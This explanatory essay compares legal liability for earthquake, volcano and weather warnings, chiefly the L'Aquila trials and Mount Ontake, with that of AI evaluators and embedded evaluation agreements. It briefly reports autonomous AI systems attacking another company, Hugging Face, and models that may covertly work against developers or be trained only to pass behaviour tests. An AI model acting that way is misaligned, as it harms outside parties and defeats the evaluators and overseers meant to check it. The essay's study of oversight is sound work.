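# Legal liability for hazard warnings: earthquake, volcano and weather scientists, and AI evaluators

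## Who issues hazard warnings and AI danger reports, and how does the law judge them?

A hazard warning is an expert's statement that an earthquake, eruption, storm or other danger may harm people in a certain place. Seismologists, volcanologists and weather forecasters issue these warnings, mostly as employees or advisers of public bodies. Since the early 2020s, other specialists have done comparable work on artificial intelligence. They test AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and report whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, or might itself act against its developer's intentions.

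Hazard scientists and AI evaluators share a legal problem. Both have to describe dangers that nobody can measure exactly, and somebody else, such as a mayor or a chief executive, decides what to do about them. If people then die, a judge who knows how things turned out may examine the experts' words years later. The uncertainty is arguably worse for AI. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of past forecasts with the weather that followed, but according to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring the danger that AI systems might escape human control. Companies report how their models score on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

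### Assessing, communicating and ordering action

A warning involves assessing how likely a hazard is and how bad it would be, communicating that assessment to the authorities or the public, and ordering action, such as an evacuation. These three tasks often fall to different people.

| Hazard | Who assesses it | Who communicates it | Who orders action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake (Italy) | Seismologists, with the Major Risk Commission as expert adviser | The national Civil Protection Department | Prefects and mayors |
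| Volcano (United States) | A Geological Survey observatory | The same observatory, through an alert level | State and county officials, park managers |
| Storm (United States) | National Weather Service forecasters | The Weather Service, with broadcasters | State and local officials |
| AI model | The company's safety team, outside evaluators, sometimes a government institute | The company, and evaluators as far as their agreements allow | The company's leaders |

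The volcanic alert level in the second row is a number or colour that an authority uses to show how active a volcano is. Some authorities tie it to access restrictions, so raising the level closes the mountain.

Italian law divides the work of warning about floods and landslides among several authorities. Scolobig (2015) explains in *The dark side of risk and crisis communication* that the regional government or the prefect (the central government's representative in a province) notifies the mayor when rainfall passes a threshold. For a small event, the mayor then consults the town's civil protection staff and declares the alert level. The prefect coordinates the emergency work for larger events. Rain above the threshold does not always lead to an alert, since experts and local officials often judge case by case.

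Formally, the scientists in such a system only advise. But they can end up doing the other tasks too, as at L'Aquila, where a court convicted seven experts in 2012 after finding that their commission had in effect addressed the public itself. With an AI model, the tasks are barely separate. The company built the model, its staff assess the danger, it publishes much of what outsiders learn, and its leaders decide on release knowing what a delay would cost them.

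Experts can make two kinds of error. A missed alarm is a danger that they did not warn of, or played down, and that then caused harm. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that did not occur. A forecaster who warns more readily will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms, and only better evidence reduces both. Once the forecast period has passed, anyone can see whether a storm warning was a false alarm. It may never become clear whether a warning about an AI model was one, because if the company responds by holding the model back or adding safeguards, nobody finds out what the model would have done otherwise.

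### Negligence

Most legal claims over warnings rest on negligence, and a claimant has to prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

For example, a driver asks a garage to check her brakes, and the mechanic tells her they are fine without looking at them. The brakes fail on a hill and the car hits a wall. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or group. The mechanic had one because he took on the job and knew she would rely on his answer. He breached it because a competent mechanic would have looked. Causation has two parts. The crash would not have happened but for his assurance, because she would otherwise have left the car at the garage, and a crash is a foreseeable result of bad brakes. The damage is her broken arm and the wrecked car.

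The claim against the mechanic can fail if one fact changes. If a proper inspection could not have revealed the fault, the mechanic was wrong but not careless. If the car slid on ice, the brakes did not cause the crash. And a stranger who overheard the remark and bought a similar car because of it could hardly argue that the mechanic owed him a duty of care.

To decide whether a hazard scientist was careless or only wrong, a court has to ask what a competent expert would have said on the evidence available at the time. This is hard once everyone knows the outcome, and harder still when the profession has no agreed standard for judging the expert. AI evaluation has no such standard for some of the dangers it covers.

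A landslide case from southern Italy illustrates duty, breach and causation. In 1998, about 16 hours of rain set off more than 100 shallow landslides above Sarno and three other towns, killing 159 people. Fifteen years later, according to Scolobig, Sarno's mayor received a five-year prison sentence for not ordering an evacuation. The two sides had argued over whether the mayor or the prefect was responsible for informing residents, which is a question of duty. They also disagreed on whether the mayor had reassured people and whether he knew enough to warn them, which are questions of breach. Causation was the hardest element because it depended on whether residents stayed at home for lack of a warning and how many would have lived if he had given one, neither of which can be tested.

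### Civil claims and criminal charges

The mayor of Sarno was tried in a criminal court, where the state prosecutes, the penalty may be prison, and the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil claim, the injured person or the family sues for money and, in common-law countries, must show that negligence more likely than not caused the harm.

Countries also differ in how careless a person must be before causing a death is a crime. England and the United States are common-law countries, whose law grew largely out of judges' decisions. Their courts generally treat a careless death as a crime only if the conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected, which English lawyers call gross negligence. Italy and France are civil-law countries, which here means that their law is based on written codes. The Italian penal code makes it a crime to cause a death by ordinary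 negligence, the same kind of fault that would make the mechanic owe the driver money.

Italian procedure also makes prosecution more likely. The constitution obliges prosecutors to pursue the crimes they learn of, whereas an English or American prosecutor may decide that a case is not worth bringing. Bereaved families in Italy can also claim compensation within the criminal trial, so the state's investigation gathers much of the evidence they need. The L'Aquila court imposed prison terms and ordered compensation in a single judgment. Experts in common-law countries can still be prosecuted, because workplace-safety statutes, for example, can punish carelessness without proof that it was gross.

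### The risk to the adviser

An expert who issues warnings risks an inquiry, a lawsuit or a ruined reputation. Specialists in the law of volcanic hazards call this managerial risk, and call the danger to the public societal risk. They analyse both in the same way. A village is at risk from a volcano if an eruption is likely, the village lies in its path and the villagers are ill prepared. An official is at risk from the courts if scrutiny is likely, the law places a duty on that official and the official performed it badly. On this analysis, someone with no legal duty has no legal exposure, however poor their advice. The legal exposure of AI evaluators therefore depends largely on whether they owe a duty to anyone, and to whom.

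Scolobig warns that officials who put avoiding personal liability first may do less to protect vulnerable communities or make decisions less openly.

### Who evaluates AI models, and what they report

Lab safety teams are the people closest to the evidence. They are employees of an AI company who assess, monitor or report the dangers of its models and their use. Microsoft, for instance, has an internal "red team" that attacks the company's AI systems to find their weaknesses. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop where the obvious objection to relying on such teams came up. Rumman Chowdhury, who then led the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

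Governments have their own testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2024 the British institute, which then had a different name, tested a nearly finished version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with its American counterpart. Organisations outside the AI companies, called third-party evaluators, also test models or review safety claims. Two of them, METR and Transluce, are nonprofits. Another, Apollo Research, focuses on whether models covertly work against their developers.

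All of them contribute to dangerous-capability reports, which assess whether a model can do, or help people do, serious harm. Such a report typically lists the models it covers, describes the tests and other evidence, and gives a level of risk and a judgment on whether the model has crossed a threshold the company set beforehand. An outsider may then review the company's reasoning. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and published original and updated versions of its review, with an appendix on the differences.

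Evaluators' conclusions can be hard to sort into "alarm" and "no alarm". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Similarly, a volcano can be restless enough for a higher alert level but not for an evacuation. If harm had followed, a claimant would have quoted the finding of low risk, and METR would have cited its remark about the threshold in its defence.

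### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is inadequate because a model can do damage inside the company long before its release, and because much of the danger depends on the controls around the model, which a test of the model alone does not reveal. This argument became stronger in 2026, after autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that no test of a final version could have caught the behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development.

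The companies settled on embedded evaluators, third-party evaluators whose staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic was first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October 2026 that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR. It also named two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, but that evaluators can see this material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. It also says that evaluators should own no equity in the firm they evaluate.

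METR publishes its own results. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The scope of this power is debatable. For the November review of the August report, METR said that Anthropic could have any non-public information redacted, and nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. METR could, however, disclose whether Anthropic had used this power and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

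OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the company had delivered something much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. The critics have the stronger case on the facts, because Transluce, one of the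 assessors, describes its access as not comparable to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Assessors at OpenAI have different rights to publish. Apollo has six people there for four months and will issue two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's freedom to explain the limits of its work in this way as essential to the agreement.

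OpenAI can also gain time. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles OpenAI issued for outside assessors in September include time to fix findings before publication, and the November protocol has a section on "responsible disclosure periods". Software companies have long asked for the same delay so that they can repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. The delay seems harder to justify when a danger already threatens people outside the company.

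Transluce has the most explicit terms. Its pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace, and must approve each team member. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives an advance copy and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full text goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found a serious danger only in an internal model, it could warn OpenAI and the committee but could not publish the finding. A court that later examined a missed alarm would have to distinguish what Transluce found from what the agreement allowed it to publish.

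## Why were the L'Aquila experts convicted, and why were six acquitted?

L'Aquila is the capital of Abruzzo, a mountainous region of central Italy that has had severe earthquakes for centuries, including one in 1703. A series of tremors began in the city in late 2008. *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (Crispi, 2018) lists about 50 in January 2009, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. Most did little harm, but walls cracked and the authorities often closed schools. The strongest up to then, of magnitude 4.1, struck on the afternoon of 30 March.

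Many residents would leave the house after a strong tremor, because their parents had taught them that a worse one could follow within hours. The criminal case came to depend on why some of them stopped doing this in the first week of April.

### Who said what before the earthquake

On the morning of 30 March, the region's civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more tremors, but the magnitude 4.1 shock struck later that day. Meanwhile, Giampaolo Giuliani, an amateur who measured radon gas, was predicting a strong earthquake. Guido Bertolaso, then head of the national Civil Protection Department, later testified that he had called a meeting of experts because of the announcement and Giuliani's predictions.

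A wiretap recorded Bertolaso explaining the meeting to Daniela Stati, the regional councillor for civil protection. Imperiale and Vanclay (2019) translate the call in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*. Bertolaso first scolded her for the press release, saying that nobody should announce that earthquakes will not happen. He then said that he would bring the country's best seismologists to L'Aquila as "more of a media move". He told her they would conclude that a hundred tremors were better than silence, because tremors released energy and so the big one would never come. He wanted people to know that the meeting was taking place "because we want to reassure and calm people".

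Bertolaso's theory about energy is wrong. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times more energy, so it would take about 2,000 tremors like the one on 30 March to release as much energy as one magnitude 6.3 earthquake.

The Department's fax to the experts asked them to analyse the scientific and civil protection issues raised by the tremors, and did not mention reassurance. But the Department also issued a press release announcing that the meeting would provide information from the scientific community.

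Bertolaso called together the Major Risks Commission, which advises the Department. Six scientists attended the meeting on 31 March. Franco Barberi, a volcanologist, was the commission's deputy president. Enzo Boschi headed the national institute of geophysics and volcanology, and Giulio Selvaggi headed its earthquake centre. Claudio Eva was a geophysicist, Gian Michele Calvi was an earthquake engineer, and Mauro Dolce ran the Department's seismic risk office. Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, represented the Department.

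De Bernardinis gave an interview to a local channel, TV Uno, a few minutes before the meeting, when he had not yet heard any of them. The transcript is in the trial court's written reasons, Tribunale di L'Aquila's *Motivazione* (2012). He said that the tremors were normal for such an area and that there was no danger. He added that the scientific community kept confirming to him that the situation was favourable, because energy was discharging continuously.

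He also said that the scientists would assess the tremors that day, that he was speaking as an operations man and no longer as an academic, and that people should stay alert without being anxious. His defenders could use these remarks. The journalist proposed a glass of wine, and De Bernardinis agreed and named a Montepulciano, although many accounts say he advised residents to relax with one.

The mayor, Massimo Cialente, and other officials attended the meeting, which lasted an hour. According to the minutes, the experts thought a strong earthquake like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, though they could not completely rule one out. They saw no reason to treat a series of small tremors as a sign that a large one was coming. Barberi added that L'Aquila would have a big earthquake sooner or later and that the only defence was to strengthen buildings. Nobody asked the regional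 officials whether they had an emergency plan. Stati closed the meeting by thanking the experts for statements that would allow her to reassure the public.

Christian Del Pinto, a seismologist who worked for the neighbouring region of Molise, had slipped in to watch the meeting, and he phoned his superior afterwards. As he recalled it in court, the experts had said that no tremor was likely to be much stronger than magnitude 4. He told his superior that if they had met a week earlier, they would have said the same about 2.8, the highest magnitude up to then. A magnitude 4 tremor had since struck, and for all anyone knew a 5 might come the next week. Del Pinto objected to treating the strongest tremor so far as a ceiling, but he did not claim to predict anything himself.

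At the press conference that followed, De Bernardinis did not correct his interview and said he expected nothing stronger for the time being. Television stations broadcast the interview, and newspapers repeated it. Late that evening, Barberi and Dolce each phoned Bertolaso to say that the meeting "went as instructed".

Two more strong tremors shook the city on the night of 5 April, at 22:48 and 00:39. Neither was stronger than the one on 30 March. This seemed to confirm what De Bernardinis had said, and people who would once have gone outside stayed in. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32. It killed 309 people, injured about 1,600 and left about 80,000 homeless.

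### The conviction of October 2012

A local lawyer filed a criminal complaint for bereaved families in August 2009, and in June 2010 the prosecutor charged the six scientists and De Bernardinis with jointly committing negligent manslaughter and negligent injury. The charges covered 37 of the 309 people who died and five who survived, because the prosecutor had to show that the experts' conduct was the reason each of them had stayed indoors.

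After 31 hearings, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven on 22 October 2012, sentenced each to six years in prison and barred them from public office for life. He also ordered each to pay €450,000 in compensation, according to *The L'Aquila Seven* (Alemanno and Lauta, 2014). Sixty-seven relatives and survivors and the city had joined the criminal trial as claimants. Most of these claimants also claimed against the Prime Minister's office, which the Department was part of, and Billi held the state liable alongside the defendants.

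Billi based the experts' duty on a 1992 statute, which makes forecasting and prevention tasks of civil protection and counts informing the population as part of prevention. The defence replied that this duty bound only the commission, and that the commission had not legally met. Its rules required ten of its 21 members to be present, but only four had come. The other three experts, Selvaggi, Dolce and De Bernardinis, were not members. Barberi testified that the commission had practically never reached ten and that he had repeatedly asked the Department to change the rule. Billi held that what the seven had actually done mattered more than their formal status, because they had come to L'Aquila as the commission and given the opinions that a commission gives.

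Billi accepted that nobody can predict the date, place or magnitude of an earthquake. He found that the experts had breached their duty by analysing the risk poorly, leaving out how fragile the city's buildings were and how many people lived in them. Specialists had known for about 20 years that many buildings in L'Aquila were weak, and Barberi and Boschi had both published on the subject. On this view, the experts could have told officials how much damage a strong shock would do, even without knowing when one would come. Billi called their assessment approximate, generic and ineffective. He also held all seven responsible for the reassurance that reached the public, including the interview, because it matched what the experts had said in the meeting.

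Crispi reports an objection by many Italian scholars that nobody can foresee the damage from an earthquake without foreseeing the earthquake. An engineer can say which houses would fall in a shock of a given strength, so the objection is unconvincing as a point about engineering. It is stronger as a point about manslaughter, which requires that the defendant could have foreseen and avoided a death. A better discussion of masonry on 31 March would not have led to any house being repaired by 6 April, so it could have saved lives only by changing what people did at night.

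### How the court connected words to deaths

Italian lawyers call the link that Billi needed "psychological causation", in which a physical event produces a belief that leads to a second physical event. Here the chain runs from a broadcast to the belief that it is safe to stay indoors, and then to a person being asleep in a building when it collapses. The belief is hard to prove because nobody can observe it, and in L'Aquila most of the people who had held it were dead.

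The courts therefore asked each victim's relatives and friends whether the victim had found the message reassuring, whether it had led them to stay in, and whether they would still have been outside at 3:32 if they had gone out after the earlier tremors. The third question mattered because someone who went out at one o'clock and returned to bed half an hour later would have died anyway.

Testimony of this kind was not enough on its own to prove causation. Under a 2002 Supreme Court ruling, an Italian judge who finds causation must rely on a scientific law or a sound generalisation from common experience, and must then rule out other explanations in the particular case. Billi used the theory of social representations, which an anthropologist presented for the prosecution. This theory, from social psychology, holds that people in an uncertain situation build a shared picture of it from what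 authoritative institutions tell them. As a fallback, Billi reached the same result from common experience.

The critics were right about the theory. A scientific law has to hold in a known share of cases, and nobody had tested how often this one held. Worse, the court's argument was circular. The anthropologist had worked from the testimony of the victims' relatives and friends, and the court then applied the theory to the same victims and used the same testimony to exclude other causes.

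The defence's more basic objection was that adults decide for themselves whether to leave the house, and that a free decision breaks the causal chain between a speaker's words and a listener's death. Billi answered that the choice had not been truly free, because the information was incomplete and untrue. Crispi argues instead that a message, true or false, helps to cause an action if the hearer treats it as a good reason to act. Whether sending it was careless is a separate question. Crispi's view seems better, because a court that infers causation from a statement's falsity has not established that anyone relied on it.

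### Why the appeal court acquitted the scientists

On 10 November 2014, the appeal court in L'Aquila acquitted the six scientists and upheld part of De Bernardinis's conviction. Billi had treated the seven as a group, attributing each man's knowledge and statements to all of them. The appeal judges examined what each man had said, to whom, and whose job it was to say it.

The judges found that the gathering had not been an official meeting of the commission. They also held that the 1992 statute would not have created a specific rule of care even for an official meeting, because it sets out the purposes of civil protection but not how to assess a risk. A court cannot convict someone for breaking such a rule if it prescribes no specific conduct. The judges therefore considered whether the scientists had been careless in the ordinary sense, given the best scientific knowledge available in March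 2009. They found no evidence that seismologists using that knowledge could have reached a different assessment. The scientists had said that nobody could predict a strong earthquake, which was correct and, in the judges' view, not reassuring.

The judges also rejected the complaint about the buildings, because the specialists at the meeting already knew the buildings were weak and had met to discuss the tremors. This does little to answer Billi, since specialists' knowledge does not protect the people who sleep in those buildings. The reasoning makes more sense alongside the court's other main finding, that informing those people was the Department's job.

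On this reading of the law, the commission's task was to advise the Department, and the Department decided what to tell the public. The invitation had not mentioned communication, and the judges found no proof that the scientists knew about the press release or any plan for a public statement. Only a participant who spoke publicly on his own initiative could be at fault for what the public heard.

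Scientists could still be liable under this reasoning. One of the six had also talked to television reporters after the meeting, and the judges considered whether those interviews made him liable. They cleared him because he had said only that earthquakes are unpredictable, and because no witness had cited his words as a reason for staying indoors.

### Why De Bernardinis remained guilty

De Bernardinis had said far more than the six who were acquitted, and the judges found him careless for giving a scientific opinion on the tremors when he was not a seismologist and had not yet heard from the seismologists he was about to meet. They also found him careless for reassuring people without any basis, partly by relying on the false theory about energy. A careful official would have listened to the experts and then published their conclusions.

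On causation, the appeal court dropped the theory of social representations and relied only on common experience, which it took to show that people usually give weight to what the authority in charge of their safety tells them, especially when it cites scientists. The judges then tested this generalisation against the evidence for each person. They looked for proof that the person had a settled habit of leaving the building at the first tremors, had encountered De Bernardinis's words directly, was reassured by them, and then changed their behaviour.

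The test applies to each victim separately, so verdicts can differ even for people who died in the same minute. Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, assolti i membri della Grandi Rischi* reports that the court convicted De Bernardinis over some of the deaths and acquitted him over others. For the acquittals, the evidence probably fell short on one part of the test, such as proof that the victim had seen the interview. The court reduced his sentence to two years and suspended it. According to Imperiale and Vanclay, it also reduced his payments to legal costs only.

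The prosecution, the families and De Bernardinis all appealed. The prosecutor, Romolo Como, had expected lighter sentences but not complete acquittals. Attilio Cecchini, a lawyer for the families, said the court had made De Bernardinis the only scapegoat.

### The Supreme Court and the rule that survived

The Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, rejected all the appeals on 20 November 2015. This confirmed the six scientists' acquittal. INGV, the institute that Boschi had headed, gives the finding as "the crime did not exist" in its notice *Judgment of the Court of Cassation*.

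In reasons published the following March, the judges held that the dispute over the quorum did not matter. The scientists had to give sound technical advice whether or not the meeting was official, and the judges found that they had done so. The Prime Minister's office, working through the Department, and local authorities were responsible for acting on that advice and informing the public.

The Supreme Court also held that proving psychological causation requires both a general reason to believe that such statements affect behaviour and evidence that the statement influenced the particular victim. Convicting on the general reason alone would punish the creation of a danger as if it were a killing. The judges accepted psychological causation in cases of negligence, rejecting the defence's argument that the law recognises influence over another person's mind only in intentional crimes, such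 as fraud or incitement.

They also moved away from the same court's 2010 ruling on the Sarno landslides, which had required officials to assume that a disaster would take the most destructive course it could. In a round table in *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), the criminal lawyer Domenico Notaro welcomes the change but doubts that it goes far enough. The court still treats harm as foreseeable if it is a concrete possibility, even where the science is unsettled. Notaro fears that this pushes officials to guard against every danger that nobody can rule out.

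Under the rule that survived, an expert who advises an Italian authority must use the best knowledge available at the time, but is not liable for how officials present the advice. Anyone who tells the public about a danger, whether as part of the job or by choice, must have a sound basis for what they say. If a baseless reassurance leads particular people to give up a precaution, and they die from the danger that the precaution guarded against, the speaker can be guilty of manslaughter even if nobody could have predicted the event. Italian judges are not strictly bound by earlier rulings, but lower courts usually follow the Supreme Court.

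The rule is easier to apply to experts who speak than to those who stay silent. The case against De Bernardinis depended on evidence that people who used to go outside stopped doing so after he spoke. An expert who says nothing leaves people's habits unchanged, so a prosecutor would instead have to show that the expert had a duty to warn and that people would have obeyed the warning.

Crispi argues that even De Bernardinis's conviction was wrong. Manslaughter requires that the defendant could have foreseen the deaths, but the appeal court showed in detail only that De Bernardinis could have foreseen the reassurance. On the deaths, it held that nobody could exclude a strong shock. Crispi objects that this does not make the deaths foreseeable, because nobody can exclude an event that nobody can predict. He adds that De Bernardinis had said he was not speaking as a scientist, and that an attentive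 viewer would have noticed that the experts had not yet met.

The argument that the earthquake was unforeseeable would also excuse a man who tells a driver that no train is coming without having looked. He cannot predict the train either, yet nobody would call the collision unforeseeable. An earthquake on a given night is much less likely than a train, so the carelessness is less serious, but it is still carelessness. De Bernardinis told people who were frightened of an earthquake that there was no danger of one. His remark about not being a scientist helps him less than Crispi suggests, because he also claimed to be passing on what the scientists had told him.

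### Bertolaso and the later civil claims

Bertolaso had planned the reassurance, but he was not among the seven. Prosecutors twice asked a judge to close the case against him. The families objected each time, and the chief prosecutor's office eventually took over the case and sought a three-year sentence. On 30 September 2016 a judge acquitted him of manslaughter. The news agency AGI (2016) reported the judge's view that Bertolaso had inspired the meeting but had not committed the crime. Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, Bertolaso assolto dall'accusa di omicidio colposo* reports a different ground, that the crime did not take place. The deputy who spoke on television was convicted, though Bertolaso had devised the "media move". This division of blame is hard to accept, but it is consistent with a rule that bases liability on which words reached the victims.

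Families who sued for compensation had mixed results. In October 2022 a civil judge in L'Aquila attributed 30 per cent of the fault for deaths in the earthquake to the victims themselves (L'Indipendente, *Terremoto dell'Aquila, per il giudice le vittime sono morte al 30%*, 2022). The ruling was still open to appeal.

In July 2024 the appeal court confirmed that the Prime Minister's office owed nothing to the families of seven students who died, and that the students had behaved incautiously by sleeping indoors. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) quotes the judges' finding that the evidence had disproved, or at least had not confirmed, the claim that the experts set out to calm the population. The judges made an exception for De Bernardinis, who in their view had contributed nothing scientific to the meeting.

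The criminal courts attributed victims' staying indoors to an official's carelessness, while the civil courts attributed it to the victims' own. Both can be right about different people, if one victim trusted the interview and another never saw it. But the combination is harsh on families, because the decision to stay in bed may count against the victim unless they can prove what their relative watched and believed in the last week of life. Alemanno and Lauta had feared nearly the opposite, that punishing experts would teach people to leave all judgment to the experts and forget what their communities knew about earthquakes.

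### Was science on trial?

Newspapers abroad compared the prosecution to the trial of Galileo, and more than 5,000 scientists signed a petition supporting the defendants that read, "To expect more of science at this time is unreasonable". Alemanno and Lauta reject the view that science was on trial. They write that the seven were accused of not disclosing that they knew a small risk of a major earthquake remained, and of judging the risk to be smaller than leading seismologists should have known it was. On this view, the case was about professional neglect and failed risk communication. Como also insisted at the appeal that it was not a trial of science, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila*.

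The charges are the best evidence for the scientists' supporters. The statements that the prosecutor listed as negligent included that nobody can predict earthquakes and that many small tremors do not amount to a precursor. The appeal court later found the experts' science correct. The prosecutor even accused them of contradicting themselves by saying both that predictions are impossible and that no prediction has a scientific basis, although these statements make the same claim. Billi then judged their seismology without appointing an independent expert to advise him on what a competent seismologist would have concluded. One Italian scholar called it a trial of science without the science. A researcher who read the 2012 judgment could reasonably fear prison for giving an accurate answer to an official who then misused it.

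The wiretap is the best evidence on the other side. Before the experts arrived, Bertolaso had decided what the public should hear, and the experts gave the councillor, Stati, what she needed. Imperiale and Vanclay call the meeting a political stunt and accuse some of the scientists of "callousness and sycophancy". The two late phone calls to Bertolaso partly support this view. But Barberi and Dolce reported that they had pleased Stati by telling her, correctly, that no tool exists for forecasting earthquakes. The calls suggest deference to the Department more than false advice, and they provide little evidence about the other four experts.

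The prosecutor never alleged that the experts should have predicted the earthquake, so "science on trial" is a wrong description of the accusation. It does fit part of the 2012 judgment, in which Billi convicted six scientists over an assessment that no independent seismologist had shown to be mistaken. The appeal court overturned those six convictions and upheld only that of an official who had told the public what the scientists thought before hearing them discuss it.

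## Can volcanologists be held liable for an alert level?

The L'Aquila case was about spoken reassurances, so the courts had to work out who had heard and believed them. An alert level is easier to prove, because anyone can look up what it was on a given day. It is harder to decide whether a careful volcanologist would have chosen a different level.

Two eruptions have led to court cases, but neither case established liability for an alert level. Officials left Mount Ontake in Japan at the lowest alert level before it erupted in 2014. In 2022 a court found that they had been careless but awarded the victims nothing, and in 2024 a higher court held that they had not acted unlawfully. After the 2019 eruption of Whakaari, also called White Island, New Zealand's state-owned volcano institute pleaded guilty to a workplace-safety offence, but the offence did not concern the volcano's alert level.

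### How an alert level is set

Observatory staff monitor a volcano mainly through its earthquakes, its gas and the shape of its slopes. Seismometers pick up tremors too small to feel, and satellite positioning stations show whether the mountain is swelling, sometimes by only a few millimetres. The staff compare these readings with the volcano's past behaviour and choose an alert level.

Japan's volcanic alert levels run from 1 to 5. The Japan Meteorological Agency sets the level, and local authorities decide whether to close the trails. The agency also publishes criteria for individual volcanoes. Its criteria for Ontake, *御嶽山の噴火警戒レベル判定基準* (2025), use level 3 for a possible eruption that would reach close to people's homes, and levels 4 and 5 for one that threatens the homes themselves. Level 2 covers the area around the crater, so it matters mostly to hikers.

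Reducing the data to a single alert level loses most of what the staff know. Suppose they think the chance of an eruption this month has risen from one in a thousand to one in fifty. An eruption is now twenty times more likely, but there is still a 98 per cent chance that it won't happen. They can leave the level alone, which leaves hikers unaware of the change, or raise it and close the summit, probably for an eruption that won't happen.

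Some eruptions also give little notice. At Ontake, all four eruptions since 1979 were steam explosions, according to the agency's commentary on its criteria, *御嶽山の噴火警戒レベル判定基準とその解説* (2025). In a steam explosion, heat turns underground water to steam until the pressure breaks the rock. Magma doesn't have to rise to the surface, so the warning signs can be faint.

Choosing an alert level is even harder when the level triggers closures. Where level 2 closes a summit, the scientists are in practice deciding whether mountain lodges and guides can work. New Zealand's scale, by contrast, describes a volcano's current activity and does not close anything by itself, which is why boats and helicopters were still taking tourists to Whakaari at level 2.

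If an alert level triggers a closure, a victim's family can argue that the correct level would have kept the victim off the mountain. If it does not, the family must also show that a tour company or landowner would have acted on a higher level.

### The warning signs at Mount Ontake

Ontake is a 3,067-metre volcano in central Japan, and its summit is busy with hikers in autumn. It erupted at 11:52 on Saturday 27 September 2014. Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths* (2024) gives the toll as 58 dead and five missing. The alert level was 1 when the volcano erupted, which the official scale then labelled "normal". Nagano Prefecture's *噴火を契機とした御嶽山の火山防災対策* recounts that a government working group later proposed replacing that word with a reminder that the volcano is active.

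The agency's criteria listed several signs that could justify level 2. The Tokyo High Court's judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, shows how the September 2014 readings compared with that list.

| Sign | On the level 2 list? | Readings in September 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more volcanic earthquakes in a day | Yes | 52 on the 10th, 85 on the 11th |
| More frequent or stronger volcanic tremor, for example six episodes a day | Yes | None until the day of the eruption |
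| Slight swelling of the mountain | Yes | Possible swelling, discussed on the 25th |
| Low-frequency earthquakes | No | One on the 14th, two on the 16th, two on the 24th |

One listed sign was therefore present 17 days before the eruption. But according to a note beside the list, the criteria were a guide, and staff should also use other data to make an overall judgment.

On 17 September the staff emailed several professors about the first three low-frequency earthquakes, which are slower vibrations produced in much the same way as tremor. The staff said they did not plan to raise the alert level unless the activity changed further, and none of the professors objected.

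Participants at a weekly review meeting discussed the possible swelling on 25 September. One showed that two positioning stations had each moved 7 millimetres away from the summit in a month, as they would if the mountain were inflating. However, the station nearest the summit had moved only 2 millimetres, and not outwards. A station at one of the other two sites had also moved almost 7 millimetres in the same weeks of 2013, when nothing was wrong. The participants concluded that the movement might be noise in the data, and the alert level was still 1 when the volcano erupted two days later.

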